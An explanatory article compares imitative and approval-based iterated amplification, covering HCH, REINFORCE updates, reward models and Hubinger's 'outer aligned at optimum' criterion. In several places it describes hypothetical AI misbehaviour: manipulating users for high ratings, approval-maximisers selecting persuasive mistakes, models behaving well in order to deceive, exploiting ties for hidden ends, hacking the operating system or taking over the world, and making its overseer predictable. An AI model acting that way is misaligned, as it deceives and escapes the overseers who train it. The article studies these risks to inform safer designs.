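# Imitative and approval-based iterated amplification

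## What is iterated amplification, and where do its two variants part?

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI model on tasks that no person can perform or judge unaided. A human works on a question with the help of several copies of the model, the model trains on what that team produces, and copies of the improved model then help the human with harder questions. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei set out the method at OpenAI in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). Its two main variants differ in how the model learns from the team. In imitative amplification, the model learns to give the answer that the team would give. In approval-based amplification, the model proposes its own answers and learns to give the ones that the team would rate highest.

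### The missing training signal

A machine learning system learns from a training signal, such as a label, a demonstration or a score. For some tasks, a program can compute the signal, such as the final score in a game of Go. For others, a person has to supply it by labelling an image, steering a robot by remote control for the system to copy, or judging how well the system did.

Christiano and colleagues were interested in tasks where both sources fail, which they call "beyond human scale". Their examples include setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. A person could perhaps judge an economic policy by watching growth for long enough, but a system that waits years for each piece of feedback will learn very slowly. Developers therefore tend to use a proxy, something easy to measure that usually correlates with what they want. This causes problems when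 a system optimises the proxy hard. If the proxy is how satisfied users say they are, the system may manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Iterated amplification tries to build the missing training signal out of smaller ones. It assumes that a person who cannot do a whole task can still split it into parts, and can do the smallest parts directly. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, uses network defence as an example. Someone who could not defend a whole collection of servers and routers can still break the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The smallest parts are jobs like deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious, which a person can do.

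### One question through the loop

Christiano and colleagues work through the example of a city choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A model could learn to copy people's judgments of such designs, but those judgments may be far from the best possible. It could instead learn from how transit systems turn out, but each new data point takes about ten years to arrive.

To answer the question "Which design is better?", a human, H, asks copies of the model, M, subquestions such as which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits further into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Construction splits again into finding comparable projects, estimating what they cost, and working out how this one differs. H then uses the subanswers to reach a verdict, which requires value judgements as well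 as facts. For instance, H must judge how much risk the city should accept. These judgements are implicit in how H combines the subanswers, not written down as a formula, and the hope is that M will learn them along with the skill.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. The human and the copies of M together are the *overseer*, because they supply the signal M learns from.

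In the 2018 version, a single run of Amp(M) splits a question only once. H asks, the copies of M answer directly, and H combines what comes back. The deeper levels come from repeating the cycle:

1. At first M answers at random and its subanswers are useless. Amp(M) is then little more than H working alone, and H can deal with only the simple questions.
2. M trains on those simple answers until it can give them itself.
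3. H can now rely on M for the simple parts, and so can answer slightly harder questions. M trains on these in turn.
4. The cycle repeats. If all goes well, Amp(M) always stays a little ahead of M, and M keeps chasing it.

In the transit case, M might first learn to estimate the cost of one comparable project, then to compare the construction costs of two designs, and eventually to compare the designs as a whole. By then it answers without splitting the question. The splitting served only to generate training data, and the finished model need not reason in the same steps. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage because solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering the whole problem at once.

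Involving the human every time would be very expensive, so in the 2018 paper a second model learns to predict H's decisions (which subquestion to ask next, how to combine the answers) and replaces H when generating most of the data. Hubinger suggests that M itself could replace the human some of the time, more often when it is confident.

Iterated amplification closely resembles expert iteration, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo Zero. In AlphaGo Zero, a slow search through possible moves improves on the network's first guess, and the network then trains to match the result of the search. The rules of Go determine who won, but iterated amplification has no such outside standard, so what counts as a good answer has to come from how the human splits questions and recombines answers.

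The method therefore depends on a human with several copies of M doing better than one copy alone. The collaboration can be inefficient. Christiano and colleagues note that if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, M still has something to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, so a task need not be easy to do in parallel. But the 2018 experiments could not test whether people can split interesting real questions in this way, because they used toy algorithmic tasks and a hand-written program in place of the human.

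### Copying answers or maximising scores

*Distillation* is the step from the slow overseer to the fast model. In the literature on iterated amplification, the word covers any training of a single model to do directly what the slower system does or approves of. Elsewhere it often has a narrower meaning. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, for example, is about training a weaker model on the output of a more powerful one. Approval training would not count as distillation in that sense, since the model never sees an answer to copy.

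Distillation is where the two variants part. The human, the copies, the subquestions and the repetition can be the same in both.

In imitative amplification, the overseer writes its own answer to the transit question, such as a recommendation of the second design with reasons, and M is trained to produce that answer. This is *imitation learning*, in which a system learns to reproduce behaviour from examples. In approval-based amplification, M writes the recommendation and the overseer scores it. To judge the recommendation, H asks copies of M whether the cost figures are accurate or whether it leaves out an important risk. The score is the overseer's *approval*, and M is trained to raise it by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries different outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that received a high reward.

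For a question Q, then, the targets are:

- **Imitative:** M's answer to Q should be the answer that Amp(M) gives to Q.
- **Approval-based:** M's answer to Q should be whichever answer Amp(M) would rate highest as an answer to Q.

Training a model to copy the overseer and training it to score well with the overseer would be nearly the same if the overseer always wrote the answer it would rate highest. Usually it will not, because people can often recognise a better plan than the one they would have written, and can also fall for a worse one. Copying ties the model to what the overseer would do, whereas scoring lets it find answers that nobody would have written. Those answers may be better than anything the overseer would have produced or, as Hubinger warns, may only sound convincing.

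The two variants also differ in what they aim at in the long run. If imitation were perfect at every round, M would answer like a human who can consult a model, which itself answers like a human who can consult a model, and so on. Christiano calls this limit HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is in effect an enormous tree of humans answering one another's questions. In the limit of approval-based amplification, humans generally alternate with models that maximise approval.

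Either variant could go wrong in two ways, so both need *outer alignment* and *inner alignment*. Outer alignment means that we would like a model that was really trying to do what the training rewards. For imitation, this depends on whether we would be happy with HCH, and for approval, on whether we would be happy with a model bent on getting high ratings from the overseer. Inner alignment means that training does produce a model that is trying to do what the training rewards. A model might instead pursue some other aim that happened to lead to good answers throughout training, and later stop meeting the objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) discusses this worry more fully, as part of an analysis of trained models that are themselves optimisers.

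### How the variants got their names

The 2018 paper treats the choice of training signal as one of three design decisions, along with which tasks to train on and how to build the amplified system. Christiano and colleagues chose supervised learning, training M to predict the amplified system's output one symbol at a time. They mention, as future work, the alternative of using the overseer to define a reward that M maximises by reinforcement learning.

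They go much further later, in a list of the experiments' simplifications, where they write that in "many important applications" they suspect they would learn a reward function from the amplified system and then train the model to maximise it. This suggests that they used copying in the first experiments more for convenience than out of commitment to it. The announcement supports this reading, since OpenAI describes the restriction to supervised learning as a limit on those experiments and contrasts it with its earlier work on human feedback, which had used reinforcement learning.

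Some readers still thought of the method as imitation. William_S (2019) starts from that picture in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, and then asks what a version based on maximising the amplified model's approval, which Christiano had also discussed, would look like. William_S calls the two versions "Imitation-IA" and "RL-IA". Christiano replied in a comment that reinforcement learning was the distillation procedure he usually mentioned when describing the scheme, with the possible exception of one post comparing it to AlphaGo Zero. The scheme allows either version, since Christiano's *Iterated Amplification*, a curated sequence of posts, presents it as a general outline into which one can substitute arbitrary algorithms for reward learning, amplification and robustness.

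The discussion under William_S's post also raised a problem with the label "RL-IA". Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that reinforcement learning could enter the scheme in two ways. One could ask the overseer for scores and train the model to maximise them. Or one could collect the overseer's own answers, infer what reward the overseer seems to be pursuing, and train the model on that reward, which is an indirect way of imitating the overseer. Shah was confident that "RL-IA" did not mean the second. Christiano replied that he normally had this second kind of algorithm in mind when he said "imitation learning". Both variants can therefore use reinforcement learning, and they differ in whether the overseer supplies answers or scores.

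Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the names now in use, "imitative amplification" and "approval-based amplification", in January 2020. The overview of 11 proposals, dated May of that year, defines both in terms of Amp(M). Imitative amplification iteratively trains M to imitate Amp(M), while approval-based amplification keeps the same setup but trains M to maximise the approval of Amp(M). Hubinger introduced the names to argue that imitation was the safer choice. By then, Christiano and the research organisation Ought had already moved towards approval, in part because a model may be too weak to copy its overseer.

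## How does each variant train the model?

A language model assigns a probability, p(A | Q), to each possible answer A to a question Q. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make some answers more probable and others less. In both variants the overseer determines which answers become more probable, but in different ways.

### Training on the overseer's answers

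Imitative amplification repeats three steps:

1. Draw a question Q from the training questions.
2. Run Amp(M) on Q and record its final answer, A.
3. Adjust M's weights to make A more probable.

Step 3 reduces a quantity called the loss:

*imitation loss = −log p(A | Q), where Amp(M) wrote A*

Averaged over all the answers the overseer might write, this loss is the *cross-entropy* between the overseer and M. It is lowest when M gives each answer exactly as often as the overseer does. Each update moves the weights a small step in the direction that raises log p(A | Q) fastest, which is the gradient:

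*imitation update = step size × gradient of log p(A | Q)*

The overseer's answer counts as fixed data. Copies of M helped to write it, but the update does not reach back through their work.

In the 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues ran four processes at once. The first ran Amp(M) and recorded every subquestion, subanswer and final answer. The second used those records to train the stand-in for the human. The third used the stand-in to produce question-answer pairs in bulk, and the fourth trained M on these pairs, using each pair about ten times before discarding it.

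In either variant, the training questions must include the subquestions that come up inside Amp(M), or the copies of M will face questions they haven't been trained to answer. The training target also changes as M changes, because the overseer contains M. Christiano and colleagues therefore built the overseer from an average of M's weights over roughly the last 1,000 batches of training data, which seemed to make training more stable.

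### Training on the overseer's scores

Approval-based amplification has M write the answer:

1. Draw a question Q.
2. Sample an answer A from M, according to M's current probabilities.
3. Ask Amp(M) "How good is A as an answer to Q?" and take its reply as a score, R.
4. Make A more probable if the score is better than usual, and less probable if it is worse.

The aim is to maximise the average score of M's answers. Nobody can compute how the score would change with a tiny change in M's weights, since the score comes from a person and several copies of a model discussing a finished piece of text. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, gets round this. It needs only the score itself and the gradient of the answer's log-probability:

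*approval update = step size × (R − b) × gradient of log p(A | Q)*

The number b is a *baseline*, an estimate of the usual score. Without it, each update would make the sampled answer more probable whenever its score was positive, even if the answer was bad. Training would still work on average, because better answers would be reinforced more strongly, but individual updates would be very noisy.

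Subtracting b does not change the average update, as long as b does not depend on the answer M has just sampled. The probabilities of all answers always add up to one, so if every answer got the same push, weighted by how often M samples it, the pushes would cancel exactly. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) gives the derivation and describes a popular choice of b, in which several answers to the same question are sampled and b for each answer is the average score of the others. *Back to Basics* (2024) recommends a simpler choice, a running average of all the scores so far.

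The two update rules are similar because both change the log-probability of an answer. Imitation training raises the log-probability of an answer the overseer wrote, always with the same weight. In approval training, M writes the answer, and the overseer's score determines the size and direction of the change.

The next round also needs a better overseer, and it is less obvious how approval training produces one. William_S was puzzled about why M learning to pick good moves in an Atari game would help anyone judge moves. His answer was that judging a move is itself a question that can be split into parts. The overseer might ask "What is the most useful information about the consequences of this move?", and M can train on that question too, with the overseer scoring how useful the information was. Better subanswers then help the overseer judge the original move more accurately.

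### One question with three possible answers

Suppose the question of which transit design is better has only three possible answers. Answer A recommends the second design, and B recommends the first. Answer C proposes an unusual combination of the two. The overseer would write C only once in a thousand attempts but would rate it very highly.

M starts by giving each answer a third of the time. It stores one adjustable number per answer, called a *logit*, and raising an answer's logit makes that answer more likely. For simplicity, the overseer stays fixed. The table shows the average first update to each logit, before multiplying by the step size.

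| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the overseer writes it | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 |
| Overseer's approval score | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| First imitation update | +0.367 | −0.034 | −0.332 |
| First approval update | +0.006 | −0.061 | +0.056 |
| M's final probability under imitation | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 |
| M's final probability under approval | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The imitation update is the overseer's probability minus M's. For A, that is 0.700 − 0.333 = +0.367. This calculation does not use the approval scores, and the updates stop when M's probabilities equal the overseer's.

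The approval update for an answer is M's probability of giving it times the gap between the answer's score and M's average score, which is 0.783 at the start. For C, that is 0.333 × (0.95 − 0.783) = +0.056. The update does not depend on how often the overseer would have written C. The updates keep favouring C until M gives no other answer.

Suppose M samples B, the worst answer. With no baseline, the update to B's logit is 0.60 × 0.667 = +0.40, so B becomes *more* probable. With a baseline of 0.783, the update is −0.12, so B becomes less probable. Averaged over all three answers, both versions give the figures in the table.

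The imitator reproduces the overseer's inconsistency. It recommends the first design 30% of the time, although the overseer rates that answer lowest, and the imitator's average score is 0.74. The approval-trained model always gives C, which scores 0.95 and which the overseer would hardly ever have thought of. C could be an excellent idea or a persuasive mistake that would fail when someone tried to build it. Training is the same in either case, because M receives only the number 0.95.

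Training eventually ends up there, but it can take a very long time. Developers would often start approval training from a model that already imitates the overseer, with probabilities here of 0.700, 0.299 and 0.001. The first updates change the logits by about +0.042 for A, −0.042 for B and +0.0002 for C. C has the best score, but M samples it so rarely that its logit hardly moves. A's logit rises about 200 times as fast, so C's probability falls at first. With small steps, it drops to about one in 40,000 before it recovers, and at a step size of 1 the recovery takes well over 100,000 updates. A real run, which learns from sampled answers, might never sample C in that time and would look as though it had settled on A.

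*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen even when the model initially gives the best answer at least one time in six. In the paper's construction, REINFORCE pushes that answer's probability close to zero while the average score keeps rising, and then needs exponentially many steps to raise that probability again. The proof uses exact average updates, so unlucky sampling is not the cause. For approval-based amplification, this means that the answer found by a finite amount of training may be quite different from the one the overseer would rate highest, so short training might miss a brilliant answer or a dangerous one.

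William_S expected each update to have practical advantages. Imitation could be faster when M starts close to good human demonstrations, because M does not have to find a good answer by chance before learning from it. REINFORCE could be faster when the demonstrations are poor or when M has trouble reproducing them exactly.

### Comparisons and learned reward models

Scores between 0 and 1 are awkward for people to give. A rater may have no absolute sense of whether a transit plan is worth 0.80 or 0.75, and the sensible score depends on what else M could have written. Any noise in the scores can also hide the small differences between similar answers.

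The overseer can instead compare two answers sampled from M and pick the better one. The result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, replaces R − b in the update. In the transit example, the overseer prefers C to A and A to B. Starting from equal probabilities, the average first updates are 0 for A, −0.22 for B and +0.22 for C, so training still moves M toward C.

Comparisons behave differently only when they form a cycle. If the overseer preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no answer would be best. Training is then like a game between two copies of M, each trained to give the answer the overseer prefers. If training converges, M produces a mixture of answers that no single answer beats on average. In this example, it gives A, B and C a third of the time each.

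The larger problem is that approval training needs a score for every answer M tries, and each score takes a person's time and many runs of M. A *reward model* avoids most of this work. Developers collect a limited number of the overseer's scores or comparisons, train a second model to predict them, and use that model to score M's answers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and Brown, 2017), people compared short video clips of a system playing Atari games or controlling simulated robots, and a reward predictor learned from their choices. They needed to give feedback on only about 0.1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it some complex new behaviours.

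The saving from a reward model would matter even more with an amplified overseer. Suppose one judgement by Amp(M) takes as much compute as 1,000 answers from M. If the overseer judged every answer, training would take about 1,000 times as much compute as generating the answers. If it judged one answer in 10,000 and a reward model that needs little compute judged the rest, the overseer would add only about 10% to the compute for generating answers. But M would then be maximising the reward model's prediction of the overseer's approval, including any errors in that prediction.

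The 2018 experiments also saved labour by using a model as a stand-in for the human, but that model predicts the human's decisions inside Amp(M), not the overseer's opinion of a finished answer.

### Why use reinforcement learning for a single score?

Reinforcement learning usually deals with long sequences of actions. A chess program makes dozens of moves before the game is won or lost, and training then has to determine which moves deserve credit for the result. In approval-based amplification, M gives one answer and gets one score. In a 2019 comment on William_S's post, Rohin Shah asked why anyone would want reinforcement learning for this, since maximising an immediate, one-step reward did not seem to involve the hard problem of assigning credit.

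Christiano replied that M still has to produce its answer one word at a time, so the algorithm still needs REINFORCE and a baseline. He thought "reinforcement learning" was the normal name for this, but he was happy to call it a *contextual bandit*. In a contextual bandit problem, a system sees a situation, picks one action and gets a reward, and the action doesn't affect the situation it sees next. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) likewise describes a contextual bandit as what a reinforcement learning problem reduces to when actions no longer affect what comes next.

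Shah then explained that, as he understood the sequential part, the state at each step is the question plus the answer so far, and each action appends one word. The reward is zero for every action except the last, where it is the overseer's score for the finished answer. Han and Hu set up language model training in the same way and note that its objective equals the average score of whole answers. The word-by-word and whole-answer descriptions agree because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so multiplying the whole answer's gradient by the score is the same as multiplying each word's gradient by the score and adding the results.

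Developers use both descriptions. *Back to Basics* argues that treating the whole answer as one action may be more appropriate when the score arrives only at the end, and the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many implementations do this. The word-by-word description helps when one wants a finer baseline, such as the *value function* Christiano mentioned, which estimates the final score from a partial answer. If the estimate rises from 0.75 to 0.90 after the second sentence, that sentence probably deserves more of the credit than the first.

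A model trained by imitation also produces words one at a time, but it doesn't have this problem because the overseer's answer supplies the right next word at every position. An approval score is a single number for the whole text.

Shah was still right, in an important sense, that the reward covers only one step. M is rewarded for the score of its current answer, not for anything that happens after the overseer gives that score. Hubinger calls this kind of reward signal *myopic*. Christiano mentioned one version that would go further, in which the overseer evaluates answers with help from an assistant it can interact with over several exchanges. He called that case generic reinforcement learning.

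### Imitation by reinforcement learning, and approval without it

A model can learn to imitate by maximising a reward as well as through supervised learning. Shah and Christiano agreed that copying recorded answers directly, known as *behavioural cloning*, is only one way to learn imitation.

Another is *adversarial training*, which uses reinforcement learning to teach M to imitate the overseer. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell the overseer's answers from M's, and M is rewarded for answers that the discriminator judges to be the overseer's. In the transit example, with M still giving each answer a third of the time, an ideal discriminator would give A a 68% chance of being the overseer's, B 47% and C 0.3%. C therefore earns almost no reward, although the overseer would have scored it 0.95. As M gives A more often, A becomes weaker evidence that the overseer wrote the answer,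 and its reward falls. When M's probabilities match the overseer's, the discriminator can only guess, and every answer earns the same reward, so the reward no longer pushes M to change.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* instead trains M on a reward inferred from the overseer's answers. If we make the common assumption that the overseer gives better answers exponentially more often, the inferred rewards are the logarithms of the overseer's probabilities, 0.700, 0.299 and 0.001. M reproduces these probabilities if it maximises this reward plus a bonus for variety, but always answers A if there is no bonus.

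Inferring a reward is less clearly a form of imitation than the adversarial method, because the inferred reward also applies to answers that the overseer never gave. If the procedure infers that the overseer likes detailed cost estimates, M might find an answer with far more detail than any person would write, and the result would look more like approval training. Inferring a reward therefore counts as imitation only if training holds M to the overseer's behaviour. If M is free to pursue the reward in any way it can, it may share the overseer's apparent goals but not its ways of reaching them.

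More recent work also uses rewards to train models to copy. In *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026), for instance, the reward for each word depends on how much more probable the word is under a teacher model than under the student.

Hubinger points out that approval-based amplification could also lead to HCH if the human decided on an answer before seeing M's, then scored M's answer by how close it was to their own. M would get the best possible score by giving the human's answer, so the scores would train it to imitate the human.

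The reverse case, approval training by supervised learning, caused some of the confusion in the 2019 discussion. William_S had described an "imitation" update that samples many answers, has the overseer rate each one, keeps the highest-rated and trains M to reproduce it. The last step is ordinary supervised learning. Shah objected that the procedure was reinforcement learning by random search, since it would work unchanged with any other reward in place of the overseer's rating. In the transit example, ten samples from the initial model would include C 98% of the time, and M would then learn to say C. Shah suggested that imitation would mean running the amplified system on many questions, recording its answers, and training M on them. William_S had called his update imitation because a human inside the overseer might carry out the same search before answering.

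## What would each variant produce if training were perfect?

Hubinger's main argument for imitation concerns what perfect training would produce. A perfect imitator would answer as an enormous tree of humans would, and we can at least ask whether we would trust such a tree. A perfect approval-maximiser would be much stranger, and Hubinger doubts that anyone could be confident it was trustworthy.

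### Outer aligned at optimum

In January 2020, Hubinger proposed a more exact version of outer alignment:

*A loss function is outer aligned at optimum if every model that reaches the lowest possible loss is trying to do what we want.*

Let L(M) be the loss of a model M, and let m be the lowest possible loss. Then every M with L(M) = m must be trying to do what we want. M can be any function from questions to answers, including functions that nobody could build.

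The word "every" makes this test strict. A single harmful model with the lowest possible loss is enough to fail it, since the loss doesn't favor a harmless model over that one. The word "trying" makes the test more lenient. One commenter thought "trying" was unnecessary, since a literally optimal model should never fail at all. Hubinger replied that a perfect imitator would still make honest mistakes, and he wanted to be able to call it aligned anyway.

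He judged the loss separately from the rest of the training process because objectives tend to outlast methods. Image classification has remained a usable objective through years of progress, while researchers soon replaced the simple networks they first used for it with better designs. An aligned objective might likewise stay useful as models improve.

### Why the optimum matters if nobody reaches it

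No real training run reaches the lowest possible loss, but Hubinger cares about the optimum because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises the measure hard. A loss that works well for today's models may stop working when stronger models push it lower. He argues that this is much less likely, though still possible, if only aligned models can reach the lowest possible loss. To support this, he considers the four kinds of Goodhart failure in a standard classification.

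In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure does not raise the goal. For example, careful planners may write long appendices, but adding pages to a bad transit plan does not improve it. In extremal Goodhart, the correlation holds over the normal range but breaks down at extreme values. For example, cheaper plans may be better value among ordinary plans, but the cheapest possible plan is to build nothing. Alignment at optimum almost entirely rules out both, because it guarantees that the relationship holds at the extreme.

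Regressional Goodhart comes from noise, since the plan with the highest score is probably both good and lucky. If quality and noise follow bell curves with equal spread, on average half of the winner's lead over a typical plan is luck. Adversarial Goodhart comes from a model with its own aims that scores well to further them. Hubinger expects these two kinds to disappear only in the limit. Before then, a model could still learn a rough stand-in for the objective, or behave well in order to deceive.

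A model can be very close to a good optimum and still be dangerous. Suppose it copies its overseer perfectly except that it gives a disastrous answer one time in a million. Its loss is only about 0.000001 above the minimum, which nobody would notice in a real training run. Approval training has the same weakness. If scores range from 0 to 1, one terrible answer in a million lowers the average by at most a millionth.

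### The limit of imitation

In imitative amplification, a perfectly trained M gives the same answer as its overseer to every question:

*M = Amp(M)*

This makes M a *fixed point* of amplification. A human with access to M gives the answers that M would have given anyway. Since M appears on both sides, we can replace the M on the right with Amp(M), and then do so again:

*M = Amp(M) = Amp(Amp(M)) = Amp(Amp(Amp(M))) = …*

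Amp(M) is a human helped by M. Amp(Amp(M)) is a human helped by humans who are helped by M. Each substitution adds a level of humans and pushes M further down. If we continue forever, M disappears and leaves an infinite tree of humans, called HCH.

Training approaches this limit one level at a time. If M0 is the untrained model and every round of training is perfect, M1 answers like a human helped by M0, M2 answers like a human helped by M1, and so on. If each human asks four subquestions, M10 answers like a tree of 349,525 humans, with 1,048,576 calls to M0 at the bottom. If people can fully break down a question within ten levels, they never need to call M0, so its random answers don't affect the result.

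The derivation requires questions to get smaller as they go down the tree. If the human always passes the transit question to M unchanged and repeats M's reply, then *any* answer from M satisfies the equation, including a bad one, so HCH is no longer the only solution.

M must also treat the overseer's answer as fixed. M helps to produce that answer, so it could lower its loss by making the overseer easier to predict. In the earlier example, the overseer gave the three transit answers with probabilities 0.700, 0.299 and 0.001, so even a perfect imitator has an average loss of 0.62. If M's help were so useless that the human always answered "I don't know", the loss could fall to zero. Hubinger notes that a model that cares about the consequences of its outputs might simplify its answers to make the human more predictable. The usual update does not reward this directly, because it treats each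 recorded answer as fixed data.

### The limit of approval

For approval-based amplification, we can again start from an untrained M0 and assume that every round of training is perfect:

- M1 gives the answer that a human helped by M0 would rate highest.
- M2 gives the answer that a human helped by M1 would rate highest.
- M3 gives the answer that a human helped by M2 would rate highest.

Suppose M3 recommends a transit design. To rate the recommendation, the human asks M2 whether the construction estimate is realistic. M2 gives the reply that would score best with a human helped by M1. That human asks M1 which past projects are comparable, and M1 gives the list that would score best with a human helped only by the untrained model.

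Now suppose that this last human gives 0.9 to a tidy list of three cheap projects and 0.8 to a longer, messier and more accurate list. M1 outputs the tidy list. Given that list, the next human rates "Yes, the estimate is realistic" above "No, it is far too low", so M2 outputs the first answer. The human at the top then gives the underpriced design the best score, so a small misjudgement at the bottom leads M3 to recommend that design.

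HCH could make this mistake too, because a human at the bottom of the tree might think of the three cheap projects. But HCH would make it only as often as people do, whereas the approval-trained model makes it whenever the misleading list scores best.

Perfect approval training would produce the approval-maximisation tree, in which the judges rely on helpers that are themselves maximising approval. Hubinger points out that this tree does not produce the answer HCH would most approve of. Finding that answer would take a single search, with only humans judging the candidates.

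| | Who gives the final answer | Who answers the humans' subquestions |
|---|---|---|
| HCH | A human | Humans |
| The answer HCH would most approve of | A model maximising approval | Humans |
| Approval-maximisation tree | A model maximising approval | Models maximising approval |

If each human asks four subquestions, M3's answer depends on four answers from M2 and sixteen from M1. Including M3's own, that makes 21 answers, each found by searching for a high score, and any of those searches could select a mistake that looks good.

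To vouch for HCH, we have to understand people and how they work together. To vouch for the approval-maximisation tree, Hubinger argues, we would also have to understand many arbitrary models, each trained to maximise the approval of a different part of the tree below it. This makes the tree's behaviour much harder to predict than HCH's, but it does not show that the tree would be harmful, and the tree might even give better answers.

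Ties make the problem worse. Suppose 1,000 versions of a transit plan all get the top score and differ only in which contractor they name. A model could always name the same contractor and still maximise approval. A perfect imitator could not do this, because it must name each contractor as often as the overseer would. *Unexploitable search* discusses the general problem of a misaligned model choosing, for its own ends, among many solutions that satisfy a reward function. The post proposes a game between models whose equilibrium would prevent this. Plain approval training includes no such game, and it fails Hubinger's test if even one optimal model exploits ties.

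### Is HCH aligned?

Knowing that imitation leads to HCH is useful only if HCH is trustworthy. Hubinger's case for trusting it is that it consists entirely of humans, whom we can choose and tell how to work. All the optimisation in the tree should then come from people and not, for example, from ideas that spread through it because they are catchy. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020), he said that if we trust the tree, we can also leave it to decide what an AI should aim for, instead of having to work that out in the abstract.

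One commenter was less reassured, because human society also consists entirely of humans and often does things that no intelligent person would have chosen.

Hubinger had said that there was a strong case for HCH being aligned if one could instruct the humans not to do things like "instantiate arbitrary Turing machines". A large enough tree of people can run any computer program by hand, with each person carrying out one step and nobody needing to understand what the program does. Wei Dai thought that the humans might find it hard to avoid running programs this way. One proposed safeguard is to let each human see only short messages, so that a manipulative text cannot corrupt them. But it is unclear how people could do complex work under that restriction except by running such programs. If they can read long messages, a misleading argument or a threat might corrupt one human, who could then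 pass it on to others.

Hubinger replied that he thought the humans would need to see long messages. He also said that forbidding the humans to run arbitrary programs might make HCH less capable, but would not make it less aligned. He saw good reasons to doubt that HCH would be competitive, but was sceptical of the reasons for thinking it would be misaligned.

Dai answered that HCH could then be aligned trivially, by telling the humans to refuse everything except simple arithmetic. Calling HCH aligned therefore means little unless one also says how capable it has to be. Hubinger accepted the point and rephrased his view. He thinks a tree of actual people with careful instructions is more likely to be too weak than misaligned. He preferred to talk about HCH for a particular human rather than at a particular level of capability, because we don't know what odd instructions a given level would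 require.

Hubinger's own work on the power of HCH supports Dai. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, he assumes that each human can solve only problems that a computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, which roughly means quickly. He proves that a perfect imitator can still solve any problem that a computer can solve in an exponential number of steps. To find the state of a computation at step 1,000, a human asks M about step 999. M's answer depends in the same way on step 998, and so on back to the start. Even if the computation has 2¹⁰⁰ steps, each step number has at most 31 digits, so each human's job stays small.

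But the humans in this proof run a program by hand, which is more or less what Hubinger wanted to forbid. The proof therefore can't show that a tree following his safety instructions would be powerful. Whether it would be depends on what people can do without such programs, and on whether they would need to search for high-scoring answers themselves.

### Problems with the definition

Hubinger notes that imitation leads to HCH only with unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. The set of training questions also has to keep growing, because a model can reach the lowest possible loss on any finite set by memorising the answers. It could answer 10,000 training questions perfectly and give harmful answers to everything else. If only those 10,000 questions counted, neither imitation nor approval would be outer aligned at optimum. Hubinger leaves the model's behaviour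 on other questions to inner alignment.

*Prediction can be outer aligned at optimum*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, examines more closely which questions should count. It starts from an apparent inconsistency in Hubinger's overview. He suggests that a model trained purely to predict data might not be outer aligned, because ideal prediction could involve considering every program that might have produced the data, and some of those programs might contain agents that predict well for a while to gain influence later. But imitating an overseer is also a kind of prediction, so if this argument counts against other predictors, it counts against imitative amplification too.

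The post's solution is to require the lowest possible loss on everything the model ever encounters, including after training. A model that always gives the right answer cannot manipulate anyone, because manipulation would require a wrong answer at some point. It is still difficult to tell whether a model is optimal in this sense, which the post treats as an inner alignment problem. Rohin Shah agreed with that classification but disliked the definition of "optimal", partly because it is hard to say which distribution of questions it refers to.

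Another objection applies even with unlimited data. A commenter named Ofer pointed out that for any optimal model, another model first hacks the operating system and then gives the same outputs. If the loss depends only on outputs, both models get the same loss, so no such loss could be outer aligned at optimum.

Hubinger's answer was to count every channel through which the model can affect the world as part of its output. Hacking the operating system would then be an output like any other. Shah objected that the best way to predict perfectly might then be to take over the world and arrange to receive only easy questions. The post favored ignoring side channels when defining outer alignment, which makes the definition workable but excludes harm done through them. Shah's objection applies equally to approval training, so it weakens Hubinger's claim that imitation is outer aligned but gives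 no reason to prefer approval.

In a discussion of the complexity proofs, one commenter argued that if perfect training would produce a model too powerful for any physical machine, then real models will never reach the optimum, and safety arguments about the optimum won't establish that they are safe. Hubinger agreed that such arguments don't necessarily carry over to real models, so he thinks researchers also need guarantees that hold away from the optimum.

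### Scoring closeness to the human's own answer

Approval training could avoid the approval-maximisation tree if the human chose an answer before seeing M's and then scored M's answer by how close it was to their own. The limit would then be HCH again.

In Hubinger's proof of the complexity result for approval-based amplification, the human's score is a computed distance between M's answer and the answer the human would have given, which reproduces the imitation objective. We can therefore infer little from the result about the power of ordinary approval training, where the human rates how good an answer is.

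Hubinger was sceptical that people could do this reliably. The human reads M's answer before scoring it, and a persuasive answer might convince them that it was what they had really meant. Someone who had chosen the second transit design might read a clever case for the first and decide that the two recommendations were broadly similar. A program could measure the distance instead, but then the human's approval would no longer be part of the training signal.

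Even with honest ratings, the limit is not exactly HCH if the human's answers vary. Suppose the human gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.700, 0.299 and 0.001, and M scores 1 for matching the human's answer and 0 otherwise. Always answering A earns an average of 0.70, while copying the human's probabilities earns about 0.58. M therefore learns to give the human's most common answer every time, and the limit is a tree of these answers, which may be an improvement on HCH.

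### The missing argument for approval

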